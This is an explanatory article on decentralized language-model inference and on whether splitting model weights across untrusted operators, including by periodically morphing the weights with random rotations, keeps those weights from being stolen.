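# Splitting AI Models Across Untrusted Operators: Does It Protect the Weights?

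## How a language model is served by strangers' machines

Decentralized inference means running a language model on computers that belong to many independent people or firms. Each computer holds part of the model on a graphics processor (GPU), does its part of the calculation, and passes the result on over the internet. Volunteers began doing this because the largest open models had become too big for their own machines. BLOOM, which the BigScience research collaboration released in 2022, has 176 billion parameters and takes up 352 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) calculated in *PETALS* that holding it would take 44 GPUs with 8 gigabytes each, or 22 with the weights compressed to 8 bits. They built a system called Petals to connect such machines, and developers of newer systems still use it as a baseline.

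Commercial networks have since adopted the same pattern, often with payment through a blockchain. Some of the companies behind them also present the split as a security feature, arguing that no participant can steal the model because none has all of it. Judging that claim requires knowing what a participant's machine receives, which takes some background on how the models work.

### Weights, layers and activations

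A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has all of them and the architecture (the sequence of calculations the model performs) can run the model on their own hardware for as long as they like.

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers; in BLOOM the list is 14,336 numbers long. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 70 of them in BLOOM, which engineers also call transformer blocks. A layer does not replace the vector. It reads it, computes a correction and adds the correction on. The running vector that every layer reads and adds to is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a typical layer turns its input *x* into its output *y* in two moves:

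*h* = *x* + Attention(*x*)

*y* = *h* + FeedForward(*h*)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. It computes a "key" and a "value" for every token, then compares each new token with the earlier keys to determine how much of each earlier value to mix in. The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return the vector to its original length. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

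Mixture-of-experts models have layers with many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one. A small component called the router picks a few experts for each token, so the model has far more weights than it uses on any one token.

Activations are the numbers that one layer computes and passes to the next. They take up much less space than the weights. One BLOOM layer contains roughly 2.5 billion weights, or about 5 gigabytes at 16 bits, while the vector it outputs takes up about 28 kilobytes per token. The weights stay the same for every user and request, so a network can leave them where they are and send only the activations, which makes decentralized inference possible.

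### Three ways to cut a model

Pipeline splitting gives each operator a run of consecutive layers, called a stage. The residual stream has the same width at every layer, so the model can be split between any two layers. Each stage passes one vector per token to the next.

Tensor splitting gives every operator a slice of the matrices in each layer. Each operator computes a partial result, and the operators have to combine these results before the next layer can start.

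Expert splitting applies only to mixture-of-experts models. Each operator holds some of the experts. At every layer that has experts, the token's vector travels to the machines holding the experts the router picked, then back.

Inside a data center, engineers use all three, often together. On the open internet, pipeline splitting has a large advantage because how often the machines must wait for one another matters more than almost anything else. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) showed this by running BLOOM on twelve virtual servers under simulated network conditions. When bandwidth was cut from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits per second, generation of short sequences stayed at 1.24 tokens per second. Raising the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 reduced it to 0.57. A pipeline of twelve servers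 waits on the network about a dozen times per token, while tensor splitting waits at every layer. With 70 layers and a delay of 50 milliseconds each way, waiting alone would take 3.5 seconds per token, even with a single exchange per layer.

Bandwidth starts to matter when a network handles many requests at once. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, put a 60-layer model on three machines with 20 layers each and ran 32 requests together, first in a data center and then across Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Each stage sent 416 kilobytes per step in both cases. The transfer took 10 milliseconds in the data center and 58 over the internet, where it made up more than half of the total time. This test used pipeline splitting, which typically moves much less data than tensor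 or expert splitting, according to Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) in *Parallax*. To reduce communication further, their scheduler favors using as few stages as possible. Chen and colleagues also use tensor splitting, but only among the GPUs inside one node.

Both design choices affect security as well as speed. Using fewer, longer stages makes the network faster but gives each operator more of the model. The three kinds of split differ in exactly what an operator can read, but in all of them, as ordinarily built, each operator holds a shard of the model as plain, usable numbers.

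### One request through Petals

Petals is a good example because its design is public and simple. A participant who offers a GPU runs a server, and one who wants text from the model runs a client. The same person can do both. According to the project's page, *Run large language models at home, BitTorrent-style*, a volunteer who has installed the software can start a server with one command.

The new server first chooses which layers to hold. It measures its internet connection and GPU speed, and takes the lower figure as its throughput. It then consults a distributed hash table, a directory that the participants maintain together without a central host, where every server lists its layers and throughput. It adds up the throughput available for each layer and picks the run of consecutive layers where the total is lowest. If layers 1 to 40 can each handle 300 tokens per second and layers 41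 to 70 only 80, a new server with room for ten layers will take 41 to 50.

The operator can override this default rule. An early copy of the start script, Hugging Face's *run server*, already has one option for the number of layers to serve and another for naming specific layers. (Hugging Face is a site where developers publish models and code.) Once the layers are chosen, the server downloads the weights from a public repository. Since a 2023 code change, Petals' *Add LLaMA support (#323)*, it fetches only the files that contain its own layers, while a client fetches only the files with the embeddings and a few small normalization weights. For BLOOM, the client's part is less than 3% of the model.

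The client, for its part, needs a chain of servers that together cover every layer in order. It sends test signals to candidate servers to measure the delay, adds the computing time that each server reports, and searches for the fastest path from the first layer to the last. Generation then goes as follows:

1. The client looks up the embedding vectors for the user's prompt on its own machine and sends them to the first server.
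2. That server runs its layers and stores the attention keys and values, so that it need not recompute them for later tokens.
3. It sends the resulting activations to the next server and a copy to the client. The two can later compare checksums to make sure that they received the same numbers.
4. The last server returns the final vector. The client computes the probabilities, picks a token, and sends that token's embedding through the chain again.

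Volunteers switch off their computers without warning, and when a server disappears, its stored keys and values are lost. The client therefore keeps a copy of every input it has sent to each stage. If a server fails, the client finds another with the same layers and resends the inputs, which lets the replacement rebuild the lost state. Borzunov and colleagues tested this method on a smaller BLOOM model with four stages and sequences of 1,024 tokens. When one transfer in a thousand failed, it ran at 7.76 steps per second, against 0.48 for a system that started over after each failure. With no failures, the simpler system was faster (15.5 against 10.7), which they attribute to their own less mature implementation. The copies also give the client a record of the activations at every boundary in the chain, which matters to anyone who wants to keep a stage secret.

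Servers can change which layers they hold. Each one periodically checks whether the network would run at least 20% faster if it moved to other layers, and if so, it downloads them and switches. This is useful because random assignment left the network without a complete chain most of the time in the designers' simulation, in which 206 servers came and went. Because of this switching, one machine can receive several different parts of a model during its ordinary work.

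BLOOM ran at 0.83 tokens per second on 14 real servers in Europe and North America. One person loading the same model piece by piece from a computer's main memory could reach at most 0.18 tokens per second.

### What a blockchain adds

Petals volunteers get very little in return. The project offers to show on its status page the name of anyone who hosts ten or more layers. In 2022, Borzunov and colleagues worried that there would be more users than servers, and suggested rewarding servers with points. Blockchain-based networks pay operators in tokens that have a market price (unrelated to the tokens of text above). A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and a smart contract is a program on it that can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules.

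Operators also register their machines through such a contract. In *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing*, Lee, António and Khan (2024) describe Atoma, one of these networks, where anyone may join as an operator in exchange for rewards and the contract assigns users' requests to the registered machines. Nobody checks who the operators are. Lee, António and Khan acknowledge that some participants are neither strictly regulated nor concerned about their reputation, and may put financial gain first.

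The usual remedy is stake, a deposit that an operator loses if others prove that it cheated. The 2022 Petals paper sketches a version in which a server pledges some of its points and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the inputs and outputs of each request. Anyone who has the inputs can redo the calculation, and if a trusted third party confirms a mismatch, the finder claims the pledged points. This check can catch wrong answers, but it can't detect that a server has copied the weights. A server that computes everything correctly and also copies its layers to another disk produces exactly the same outputs as an honest one, so there are no grounds for taking its deposit.

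### Three goals and one threat

Three parties have a stake in these networks: the model owner, who trained the model or holds the rights to it; the operators, who run the machines; and the client's user, who wants answers. Petals' developers say that every model they serve is already openly available, so no model owner has a secret to protect. Keeping the weights secret was never one of the design's aims, and the lack of secrecy shouldn't be counted as a flaw. Secrecy becomes an issue only when somebody proposes to put a proprietary model on such a network.

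The word "privacy" in this field covers at least two different goals, and a third often gets mixed in:

- **Secret weights.** The model owner wants no operator to end up with a working copy of the model.
- **Private prompts.** The user wants no operator to read what goes in or comes out.
- **Correct outputs.** The user wants the answer that the promised model would really give, and not that of a cheaper substitute or a tampered one.

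A method can achieve one of these without helping the others. Borzunov and colleagues suggest that a client run the same data through several separate chains and compare the results. This helps with correctness but shows the prompt to more strangers. They also warn that the servers with the first layers may be able to recover the user's text from the vectors they receive, and advise people with sensitive data to use only trusted servers or set up a closed network.

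Lee and colleagues make the same distinction among blockchain tools. Two of the methods they discuss, Atoma's sampling protocol and "optimistic" verification, check that outputs are correct but protect neither prompts nor weights. With a third, the zero-knowledge proof, a model owner can run the model on its own hardware and prove that the calculation was correct without revealing the weights, but the machine running the model still processes the prompt in plain text. They estimate that proving a 100-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take at least 25 hours. A network that advertises verified or private inference may therefore be offering correct outputs or private prompts without protecting the weights.

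The threat to secret weights is the operator, who controls the machine. Unless some special protection prevents it, the operator can read the memory and disk, log every activation that passes through, alter the software, and keep a copy of everything the network has sent, even after leaving. Cryptographers distinguish an adversary who follows the protocol but records everything from one who also breaks the rules. In an ordinary Petals-style network, the first kind can already copy the shard it serves. Operators may also pool what they have collected, or one person may run many servers under different names.

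Such an adversary wants enough of the weights to run the model, or something close to it, without the owner. The adversary could also get a similar result by querying the model many times and training an imitation on the answers. Any model that outsiders can query faces that risk, and splitting the weights doesn't change it.

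## The case that one part of a model is worth little

An operator who copies a shard has a piece of a model that can't generate text on its own. To get a working model, the operator has to replace the missing weights, most obviously by training new ones. If that costs nearly as much as training a whole model from scratch, the copied shard saves the operator very little. On this view, splitting leaves theft possible but rarely profitable.

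Whatever secrecy the split provides also requires almost no extra work, because a decentralized network has to split the model anyway. Cryptographic methods hide weights far more thoroughly, but they make the calculation much slower.

### Alice and Bob

Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, made this idea measurable in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*. They wanted two parties to be able to train a model together so that neither could use it without the other's consent. They weren't thinking of volunteer networks.

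In their example, Alice holds the model's first layer and Bob holds the rest. At each training step, Alice runs the data through her layer and sends the activations to Bob. Bob finishes the calculation, compares the result with the correct answer, and works backward through his layers to find how each weight should change. He then sends Alice the gradients, the numbers she needs to adjust her layer. Neither sends the other any weights.

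The alternatives at the time were homomorphic encryption, which lets a machine calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and secure multiparty computation. Martic and colleagues put the computational overhead at more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times for secure multiparty computation, which also needs over 16 bytes of communication for every multiplication of two 16-bit numbers. They concluded that neither could be used to train large networks. Alice and Bob do ordinary arithmetic, and their only overhead is sending activations and gradients.

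They give up any mathematical guarantee. Suppose Bob wants to steal the model. He has his own layers, he knows the architecture, and he has the entire training data set (or, if the model plays a game, a copy of the game). How much training does he need to replace Alice's layer and recover the original performance? Martic and colleagues call this the model completion problem.

These assumptions favor the thief. An operator on a commercial network usually wouldn't have the owner's training data. Bob is also missing only one layer, while an operator who runs one of a dozen stages is missing most of the model. Such an operator can't be better off than Bob, since Bob could throw away some of his weights.

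### Putting a number on it

Completion hardness is the amount of training needed to complete the model, as a fraction of the amount needed to train it originally. Martic and colleagues measure training in steps, assuming that every step takes about the same resources.

They also want to measure partial recovery, since a thief may settle for a worse copy. They do this with a number α between 0 and 1, which sets a target for the model's loss (its error on test data):

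*target*(α) = α × *best loss* + (1 − α) × *untrained loss*

At α = 1, the thief has to match the best result of the original training. Lower values allow a worse model. For example, an image classifier might pick the wrong category out of 1,000 99.9% of the time before training and 25% after. The target error rate is then about 32% at α = 0.9, 40% at α = 0.8, and 62% at α = 0.5. So a copy that has recovered "80%" in this sense makes considerably more mistakes than the original.

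Completion hardness is then:

*hardness*(α) = inf over *R* of E[ *steps for retraining method R to reach target*(α) / *steps for original training to reach target*(α) ]

E is the average over random variation between runs. The infimum (inf) means, in effect, that the fastest available retraining method determines the hardness. If the original training reached its best result after 100,000 steps and the fastest retraining reaches it after 40,000, the hardness at α = 1 is 0.4. Hardness can't exceed 1, because the thief can always ignore the stolen weights and repeat the original training.

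The denominator changes with α, so hardness at the lower targets is easy to misread. Suppose the original training reached the α = 0.8 target after only 20,000 of its 100,000 steps. A hardness of 0.1 at that target then means 2,000 steps, or 2% of the full training run.

### What the experiments found

Martic and colleagues trained five kinds of network, replaced one layer or block with fresh random weights, and measured how long it took to recover. They tried four ways of retraining:

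- training the whole network again, old and new weights together;
- freezing the old weights and training only the new ones;
- putting a larger replacement in the gap, since networks with spare weights often learn faster;
- drawing the new random weights from a different distribution.

They used the first two on every network and the last two only on A3C, a program that learns to play Atari video games. The larger replacements did worse there and often never regained full performance. Changing the distribution made no clear difference.

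Two of the networks, AlexNet and ResNet50, classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images. Each of AlexNet's eight layers replaces its input with a new output. ResNet50 is a 50-layer residual network, which means that its blocks add to a running signal, as the layers of a language model do.

The other three are reinforcement learning agents, which act in a game, receive rewards and adjust. A3C and Rainbow each trained on one Atari game at a time, and their results are averages over 44 games for A3C and 54 for Rainbow. IMPALA trained for a billion steps on 28 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments. The researchers left out games and levels that the original agents had played badly. They repeated each experiment three times for the image classifiers and Rainbow, five times for IMPALA and ten times for A3C.

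The table gives the median hardness for the faster of the first two methods. Each range covers the different layers or blocks the researchers reset.

| Network | Full recovery (α = 1) | α = 0.8 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.39–0.44 | 0.08–0.22 | 0.06–0.18 |
| ResNet50 | 0.34–0.36 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.02–0.09 |
| A3C | 0.11–0.66 | 0.05–0.57 | 0.06–0.42 |
| Rainbow, past experience erased | 0.70–0.71 | 0.59–0.66 | 0.49–0.58 |
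| Rainbow, past experience kept | 0.39–0.52 | 0.26–0.35 | 0.25–0.34 |
| IMPALA | 0.39–0.51 | not reported | 0.28–0.62 |

The first column is central to the argument for splitting. Bob has every layer but one, all the data and the original training program, yet in many of these cases he still has to pay about 40% of the original cost to recover the whole model.

The size of the missing part made little difference. AlexNet's first layer has about 35,000 weights and its second fully connected layer has 16.8 million, yet their hardness scores were 0.39 and 0.41. Martic and colleagues also built a smaller and a larger AlexNet, with 7.5 million and 54.7 million weights, and found no significant difference in hardness between them. These results favor an owner who wants to keep one layer and give the rest to untrusted operators, because withholding about 0.14% of AlexNet's weights hindered a thief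 almost as much as withholding most of them.

Which layer was missing mattered more in A3C. The first layer was the hardest to replace, at 0.66, and layers became steadily easier to replace toward the output. The value head was the easiest, at 0.11. This small component predicts future rewards during training and isn't needed to choose a move, so an owner would gain almost nothing by withholding it.

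Martic and colleagues conclude that reinforcement-learning agents are harder to complete than image classifiers, though the upper layers of A3C are exceptions. Their plausible explanation is that an agent with a damaged layer plays badly, so it no longer reaches the situations from which it could relearn good play. Rainbow allows a direct test because it stores its last million moves and their results. When the thief had these records from the trained agent, full recovery took 0.39 to 0.52 times as much training as the original. Without them it took about 0.70 times as much, so access to data the finished model had produced saved a good part of the training.

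The other columns are less favorable to splitting, especially for ResNet50. Recovery to α = 0.8 never took more than 8% of the steps the original training needed to reach that level. Martic and colleagues suggest that residual networks spread their features over many layers, so losing one layer does less damage. That makes ResNet50 a closer comparison for language models than AlexNet, but neither can replace tests on language models themselves.

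### Why the thief may pay less

Every number in the table is an upper bound on the compute a thief would need. Completion hardness depends on the fastest possible retraining method, and the researchers could only test the methods they thought of. If one of their runs succeeded with 40% of the original training compute, someone else might still find a method that needs only 4%. Martic and colleagues acknowledge this and add that much faster methods probably exist.

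An owner instead needs a lower bound, showing that no method can do better than some figure, and the experiments don't provide one. An operator with a single stage is still worse off than Bob, as noted earlier, but that may not mean much if it turns out that Bob needs few resources.

The 2018 experiments give evidence of such slack. For one block of ResNet50, the recovery cost at α = 0.9 was 0.39 when the researchers retrained the whole network and 0.15 when they froze the old weights. At full recovery, retraining the whole network did better, and freezing the old weights was no better than starting from scratch for any part of either image classifier. A thief could start with one method and finish with the other, a combination that isn't among the four methods the researchers describe.

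The near-constant 40% may also be partly due to how the researchers set up the retraining. Engineers reduce the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, at fixed points during training, and the error often falls sharply right afterward. AlexNet's original training had its first reduction after 60,000 batches of images, and the retraining had it after 30,000. At α = 0.9 the hardness was 0.5 for every layer, with no variation between runs. That is exactly the ratio of 30,000 to 60,000, so the schedule probably determined the hardness, at least at that target. If so, an earlier reduction might have shortened the retraining further. A completely fresh network might also have learned faster on the new schedule, in which case some of the reduction in training had nothing to do with the stolen weights. Martic and colleagues report no such run, so the experiments can't separate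 the two effects.

Repair methods have improved since then. *Train Overcomplete, Deploy Compact* (2026), for example, describes a way to restore language models after pruning (removing weights to save memory) by training only the damaged blocks on stored activations.

Martic and colleagues also concede that they tested only the loss of whole layers. They expect that a model with some weights missing from every layer would be easy to complete, because dropout, a common training technique, already teaches networks to cope with that kind of loss. Tensor splitting leaves gaps of this kind. They also note that an attacker might have recorded earlier activations, as any Petals operator could, or might be able to insert their own training data. They call for more research into the security of splitting, which they suggest only as a possibility for "some settings where training is very expensive."

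They suggest that developers could strengthen it by searching for architectures that are especially hard to complete, since a computer can measure completion hardness automatically. That would make the known attacks harder, but it wouldn't rule out a better attack.

### Charging for access

Later versions of the argument focus more on money than on consent. Alexander Long, who founded Pluralis Research in 2023, wants large groups of people to train models together over the internet and earn a return on them. He doubts that volunteers could ever do this. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), he points out that the volunteer computing project Folding@home peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS (1.2 billion billion operations per second) in March 2020, while the 350,000 processors that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 could in theory deliver about 350 exaFLOPS.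 Payment attracts far more hardware. By his figures, Bitcoin mining drew an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, some 70 times what Meta's processors would use.

The money has to come from the people who use the finished model. *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* (Long, 2024) proposes that contributors earn credentials in proportion to the computing they supply. Running the model uses up a credential, and the network then issues a new one to the contributors, who can sell it. The credentials are worth buying only if there is no other way to run the model.

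A leaked copy would therefore ruin the business, especially because, as Long acknowledges, a well-optimized data center can run the same model at lower cost than a network of scattered machines. Anyone who obtained the weights could undercut the people who had paid for the training. Long proposes to prevent this by splitting the model. *A Third Path* (2025) describes models whose full set of weights never exists in one place, so that no participant can set up a private copy and the network can keep charging for access.

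Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, put this in the language of economics. A product is excludable to the extent that the seller can keep people who haven't paid from using it. They measure this with an excludability ratio:

*excludability ratio* = *computing needed to obtain an equivalent model* / *computing needed to train the original*

"Equivalent" means performing within a chosen tolerance of the original. The ratio is close to completion hardness, except that its numerator includes what the thief spends on taking part in the network. It is 1 if the thief has to train from scratch and 0 if someone hands over the weights.

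Long's 2024 papers set the very strict standard that extracting the model should take more computing than training it. Taken literally, that means the stolen weights should be worthless, since training from scratch is always an option. Long and colleagues now consider extraction very likely to be out of reach of individual attackers and coalitions if it takes more than a tenth of the computing needed for training. The 40% from the 2018 experiments would easily pass that test. Some of the partial recoveries of ResNet50 would not, if a customer were content with a weaker copy.

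The 0.1 is a judgment about who can afford what, so it depends on how much the model cost to train. Long puts the cost of training BLOOM at about 3 million euros. A tenth of that is 300,000 euros, which many companies could afford, and even 40% would be only 1.2 million euros. For a model that cost 200 million dollars to train, a tenth is 20 million dollars, which would stop nearly any individual but not a rival laboratory or a government. Long expects the approach to work only for large models, mainly because each machine then holds a smaller fraction of the model.

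At a ratio of 0.4, theft can still be worthwhile for those who can afford to rebuild the rest of the model. Someone who was going to spend 200 million dollars on a similar model would save up to 120 million by starting from the stolen weights. The barrier shuts out thieves who can't raise the remaining 80 million. The cost of rebuilding also roughly limits the price of access, because a customer whose bills approach that cost has a reason to rebuild the model.

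So far, only the training half of Long's plan has public results. Pluralis reports that 330 contributor nodes trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters, and its *What is Agora?* lists a 13-billion-parameter test from September 2026. Neither source describes customers paying for access to a model that nobody can extract.

The economic case depends on the attacker missing some part of the model. Long and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker collects every stage of an ordinary split model, the ratio falls to nearly zero, because taking part in the network costs so little compared with training. They therefore propose to keep changing the weights as well as splitting the model, so that stages copied at different times no longer work together.

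## The case for parts that stop fitting together

Long and colleagues call a model protected in this way an Unextractable Protocol Model. Their paper, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, focuses on what they call a piecewise Sybil attack. In a ten-stage network, for example, an operator who can serve only one stage at a time copies stage 4, leaves, rejoins under a new name, copies stage 9, and continues until it has every stage. In their setting, the network assigns machines to stages at random and the attacker controls only a small fraction of the machines, so the attacker is very unlikely to hold every stage at once. But training and inference last long enough that even an attacker with a small fraction of the machines can eventually copy every stage.

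If the weights keep changing, an attacker has to copy all the stages at almost the same moment for them to fit together. Long and colleagues rely on this instead of trying to stop an attacker from collecting the stages, because they consider cryptographic protection too slow for large models, and central identity checks would restrict who can join.

### Changing the weights without changing the model

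Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. Take the boundary between two stages, leaving aside for now some complications of real language models. The earlier stage ends by multiplying its activations by a matrix *V* (the exit matrix), and the later stage begins by multiplying what it receives by a matrix *U* (the entry matrix). Only their combined effect matters for the output. The operators can therefore insert an identity matrix *I*, which leaves every vector as it was, and write it as an invertible matrix *T* times its inverse:

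*VU* = *VIU* = *V*(*TT*⁻¹)*U* = (*VT*)(*T*⁻¹*U*)

The operator of the earlier stage generates a random *T* and sends it to the operator of the later one. The first operator replaces *V* with *VT*, the second replaces *U* with *T*⁻¹*U*, and both delete *T*. This changes neither the sizes of the matrices nor the model's outputs. At fixed intervals, the operators repeat the procedure on the current matrices with a new *T*. Long and colleagues call each round a morphing step.

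Vectors of two numbers are enough to show the effect. Suppose the vector *x* = (3, 1) reaches the exit matrix, and the operators carry out two morphing steps. With a slash between the rows of a matrix, the transforms are:

*T*₁ = (0, 1 / −1, 0)

*T*₂ = (0.6, 0.8 / −0.8, 0.6)

| Copies used | *V* | *U* | Activations *xV* | Output *xVU* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both original | (2, 0 / 1, 1) | (1, 1 / 0, 2) | (7, 1) | (7, 9) |
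| Both after *T*₁ | (0, 2 / −1, 1) | (0, −2 / 1, 1) | (−1, 7) | (7, 9) |
| Both after *T*₂ | (−1.6, 1.2 / −1.4, −0.2) | (−0.8, −2 / 0.6, −1) | (−6.2, 3.4) | (7, 9) |
| Original *V*, *U* after *T*₂ | (2, 0 / 1, 1) | (−0.8, −2 / 0.6, −1) | (7, 1) | (−5, −15) |

The weights and the activations change at every step, but the output stays at (7, 9) as long as both matrices come from the same moment. An attacker who copied the earlier stage at the start and the later stage after both steps gets (−5, −15).

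To repair this pair, the attacker needs the bridge matrix, which here is the product *T*₁*T*₂, or (−0.8, 0.6 / −0.6, −0.8). Multiplying the old *V* by it gives exactly the current *V*. In general, for an earlier stage copied at step *t* and a later stage copied at step *t′*, the bridge matrix is the product of every transform from step *t* + 1 to step *t′*.

The attacker may know part of the bridge, because it received *T*₂ when it served the later stage during the second morphing step and could have kept it. *T*₁ passed between two other operators, who deleted it. In general, the attacker knows only the last factor. But if a single morphing step separates the two copies, that factor is the whole bridge and the copies fit together. Long and colleagues therefore make every newcomer wait two steps before serving a stage. With a morphing step every 30 seconds, the wait is one minute, which they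 say the network would need for authentication checks anyway.

In two dimensions, an attacker could find the bridge matrix by trial and error. But in Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models tested, each vector has 2,048 numbers and the bridge matrix has about 4.2 million.

### Normalization and skip connections

Most current language models rescale each token's vector before a block processes it. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned scale. The rescaling happens before the entry matrix is applied, so the *T*⁻¹ in that matrix comes too late to undo any effect *T* has had on the vector's length.

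Long and colleagues move the learned scales into the entry matrix and multiply the vector by an extra matrix *Q* before measuring its length. *Q* starts as a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. At each morphing step, the operator replaces *Q* with *T*⁻¹*Q*. This cancels the *T* in the incoming vector, so the operator divides by the same number as in the original model. If *T* is orthogonal, it doesn't change the vector's length, so *Q* makes no difference to the result. In the example above, (7, 1), (−1, 7) and (−6.2, 3.4) all have the same length.

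The other complication is that a transformer layer adds its corrections to the running vector, so part of the input skips past the layer's calculations. Suppose the vector arrives as *xA*, where *A* is the product of all transforms so far at the front of the layer. The corrections have to leave in the form that the next stage can use, which depends on *B*, the product of all transforms at the back. The layer can't add a vector in one form to a correction in the other. The operator therefore places a matrix on the skip path that converts between them:

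*skip matrix* = *A*⁻¹*B*

This matrix starts as the identity and changes whenever the transforms at either boundary change. A full transformer layer has two skip paths, one around attention and one around the feed-forward block, with another transform between them.

The skip matrix matters for security because it ties a stage to both of its neighbors. Long and colleagues distinguish two cases:

- **Partial incompatibility:** the stage's weights divide into two groups, one depending only on the transforms at the front boundary and the other only on those at the back.
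- **Full incompatibility:** at least one weight matrix depends on the transforms at both boundaries.

A simple network without skip connections is only partially incompatible, which lets an attacker solve one boundary at a time. Suppose the attacker has copies of stages 1 and 2 from March that fit together, and copies of stages 2 and 3 from June that do too. The attacker can build a working stage 2 from the front half of the March copy and the back half of the June copy. Full incompatibility leaves no such halves to combine, so all the stages have to match at once. Because the attacker may know the transforms for neighboring steps, Long and colleagues assume that copies from any three consecutive steps are good enough.

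They estimate the chance that an attacker collects a matching set over *N* morphing steps as follows, where *p* is the attacker's share of the machines, *R* the number of copies of each stage and *S* the number of stages:

*full incompatibility*: (*N* − 2) × (3*pR*)^*S*

*partial incompatibility*: [(*N* − 2) × (3*pR*)²]^(*S* − 1)

For example, an attacker might control 0.1% of the machines running a model split into ten stages, with ten copies of each stage. Over a million morphing steps, which take nearly a year at 30 seconds each, the attacker's chance of collecting a working set of stages is less than one in a billion under full incompatibility. Under partial incompatibility, the approximate formula gives a value above 1, which is not a valid probability, and the exact formula gives near certainty.

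The protection also depends heavily on the attacker's share of the machines. For an attacker with 1% of them, the exact formula for full incompatibility gives about a 76% chance of success over the same year. This overstates the danger because the formula assumes a fresh random assignment at each step, whereas Long and colleagues also want each machine to keep its stage and the network to favor machines that have waited longest. The number of machines one party can register therefore still matters, even with the transforms in place.

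### Why the transforms are random rotations

Any invertible matrix would work in exact arithmetic. Real machines round the results of each multiplication, and the operators multiply thousands of transforms into the same weights. The worst-case error depends on the condition number of *T*, which is the most that *T* stretches any vector divided by the least. The error bound grows in proportion to the number of transforms if that ratio is 1, and exponentially if it is above 1. With a ratio of 1.02, the bound after 10,000 transforms includes a factor of 1.02 to the power 10,000, or about 10⁸⁶.

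Orthogonal matrices preserve the length of every vector, so their condition number is exactly 1. They are also easy to invert by swapping rows and columns. Long and colleagues draw them from the Haar distribution, which favors no orthogonal matrix over another, so an attacker has no reason to try some candidates first. In their checks, a transformed weight matrix was almost uncorrelated with the original.

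The researchers also tried matrices that stretch some directions slightly more than others. They hoped the uneven stretching would add fine-grained distortions, which an attacker would find harder to train away because neural networks tend to learn smooth patterns before fine-grained ones. A parameter ε sets the amount of stretching, with ε = 0 for an orthogonal matrix.

### What the transforms cost

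In their main test of accuracy, Long and colleagues put two small open models, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, through 10,000 morphing steps each and measured their perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options. With 32-bit weights, perplexity changed by less than 0.01.

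With 16-bit weights, which use less memory, rounding errors built up until the models were unusable. Long and colleagues solved this by keeping a high-precision copy of the weights on disk. At each morphing step, the operator applies the transform to that copy and loads a rounded version onto the GPU. Both models then stayed stable for all 10,000 steps, or about three and a half days of service at one step every 30 seconds. Their error formula suggests that the error would also be manageable over a year.

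To assess the overhead, they considered Llama 3.2 1B on an Nvidia A100 data-center GPU, processing four sequences of 1,024 tokens at a time. Morphing every 30 seconds added about 3% to latency, 0.1% to bandwidth and 10% to GPU memory. The extra memory holds four additional matrices per layer, two for normalization and two for the skip paths. They said one morphing step takes about 0.05 seconds, less than 0.2% of the 30-second interval. The 3% latency increase would make sense if one GPU spent 0.05 seconds on each of the model's 16 layers in turn, but they don't explain the calculation.

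This overhead would be larger for a large model on slow connections. The number of entries in a transform is the square of the vector length, and the work of generating it grows roughly with the cube. BLOOM's vectors are seven times as long as Llama 3.2 1B's, so a transform for BLOOM would have about 205 million entries, or 411 megabytes at 16 bits each. Sending it over a 100-megabit connection would take 33 seconds, longer than the interval between morphing steps. Generating it could take up to 17 seconds on the same GPU, if the work does grow with the cube.

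The operators could reduce the traffic by sending a short random seed from which both generate the same matrix. They could also morph less often, but that would give an attacker more time to gather stages that still fit together.

Training also restricts the choice of optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Most optimizers keep a running average of past gradients, which the operator has to transform along with the weights. AdamW, a very common choice for language models, also keeps an average of the squared gradients. Squaring removes the gradients' signs, and without them nobody can calculate the transformed average from the stored one. Long and colleagues therefore used Muon, a newer optimizer that doesn't need squared gradients.

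They trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on 1.9 billion tokens of web text, morphing the weights after every half million tokens. The smallest model, with 124 million parameters, finished with a loss of 3.27 under orthogonal transforms and 3.28 with no transforms. The largest finished with 3.17 and 3.16, respectively. Uneven stretching was harmless at ε = 0.01, but at ε = 0.1 the largest model's loss rose to 4.48. In a separate measurement, transforming the weights every 100 training steps added 1.6% to the training time.

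### Retraining a stitched model

An attacker who can't compute the bridge matrices can still join the mismatched stages and train the result until it works. Long and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 1B. They treated each layer as a separate stage, transformed the weights so that no two neighboring layers matched, and retrained the stitched model on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. They ran the test on both Meta's released weights and a version they had trained themselves on FineWeb.

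Before retraining, the stitched models had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. Retraining them to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computing needed to train a fresh model to the same level, and reaching 17 took about 80%. Larger values of ε slightly increased the computing needed to reach 20. For a target of 17, any uneven stretching raised it to roughly the amount needed to train from scratch.

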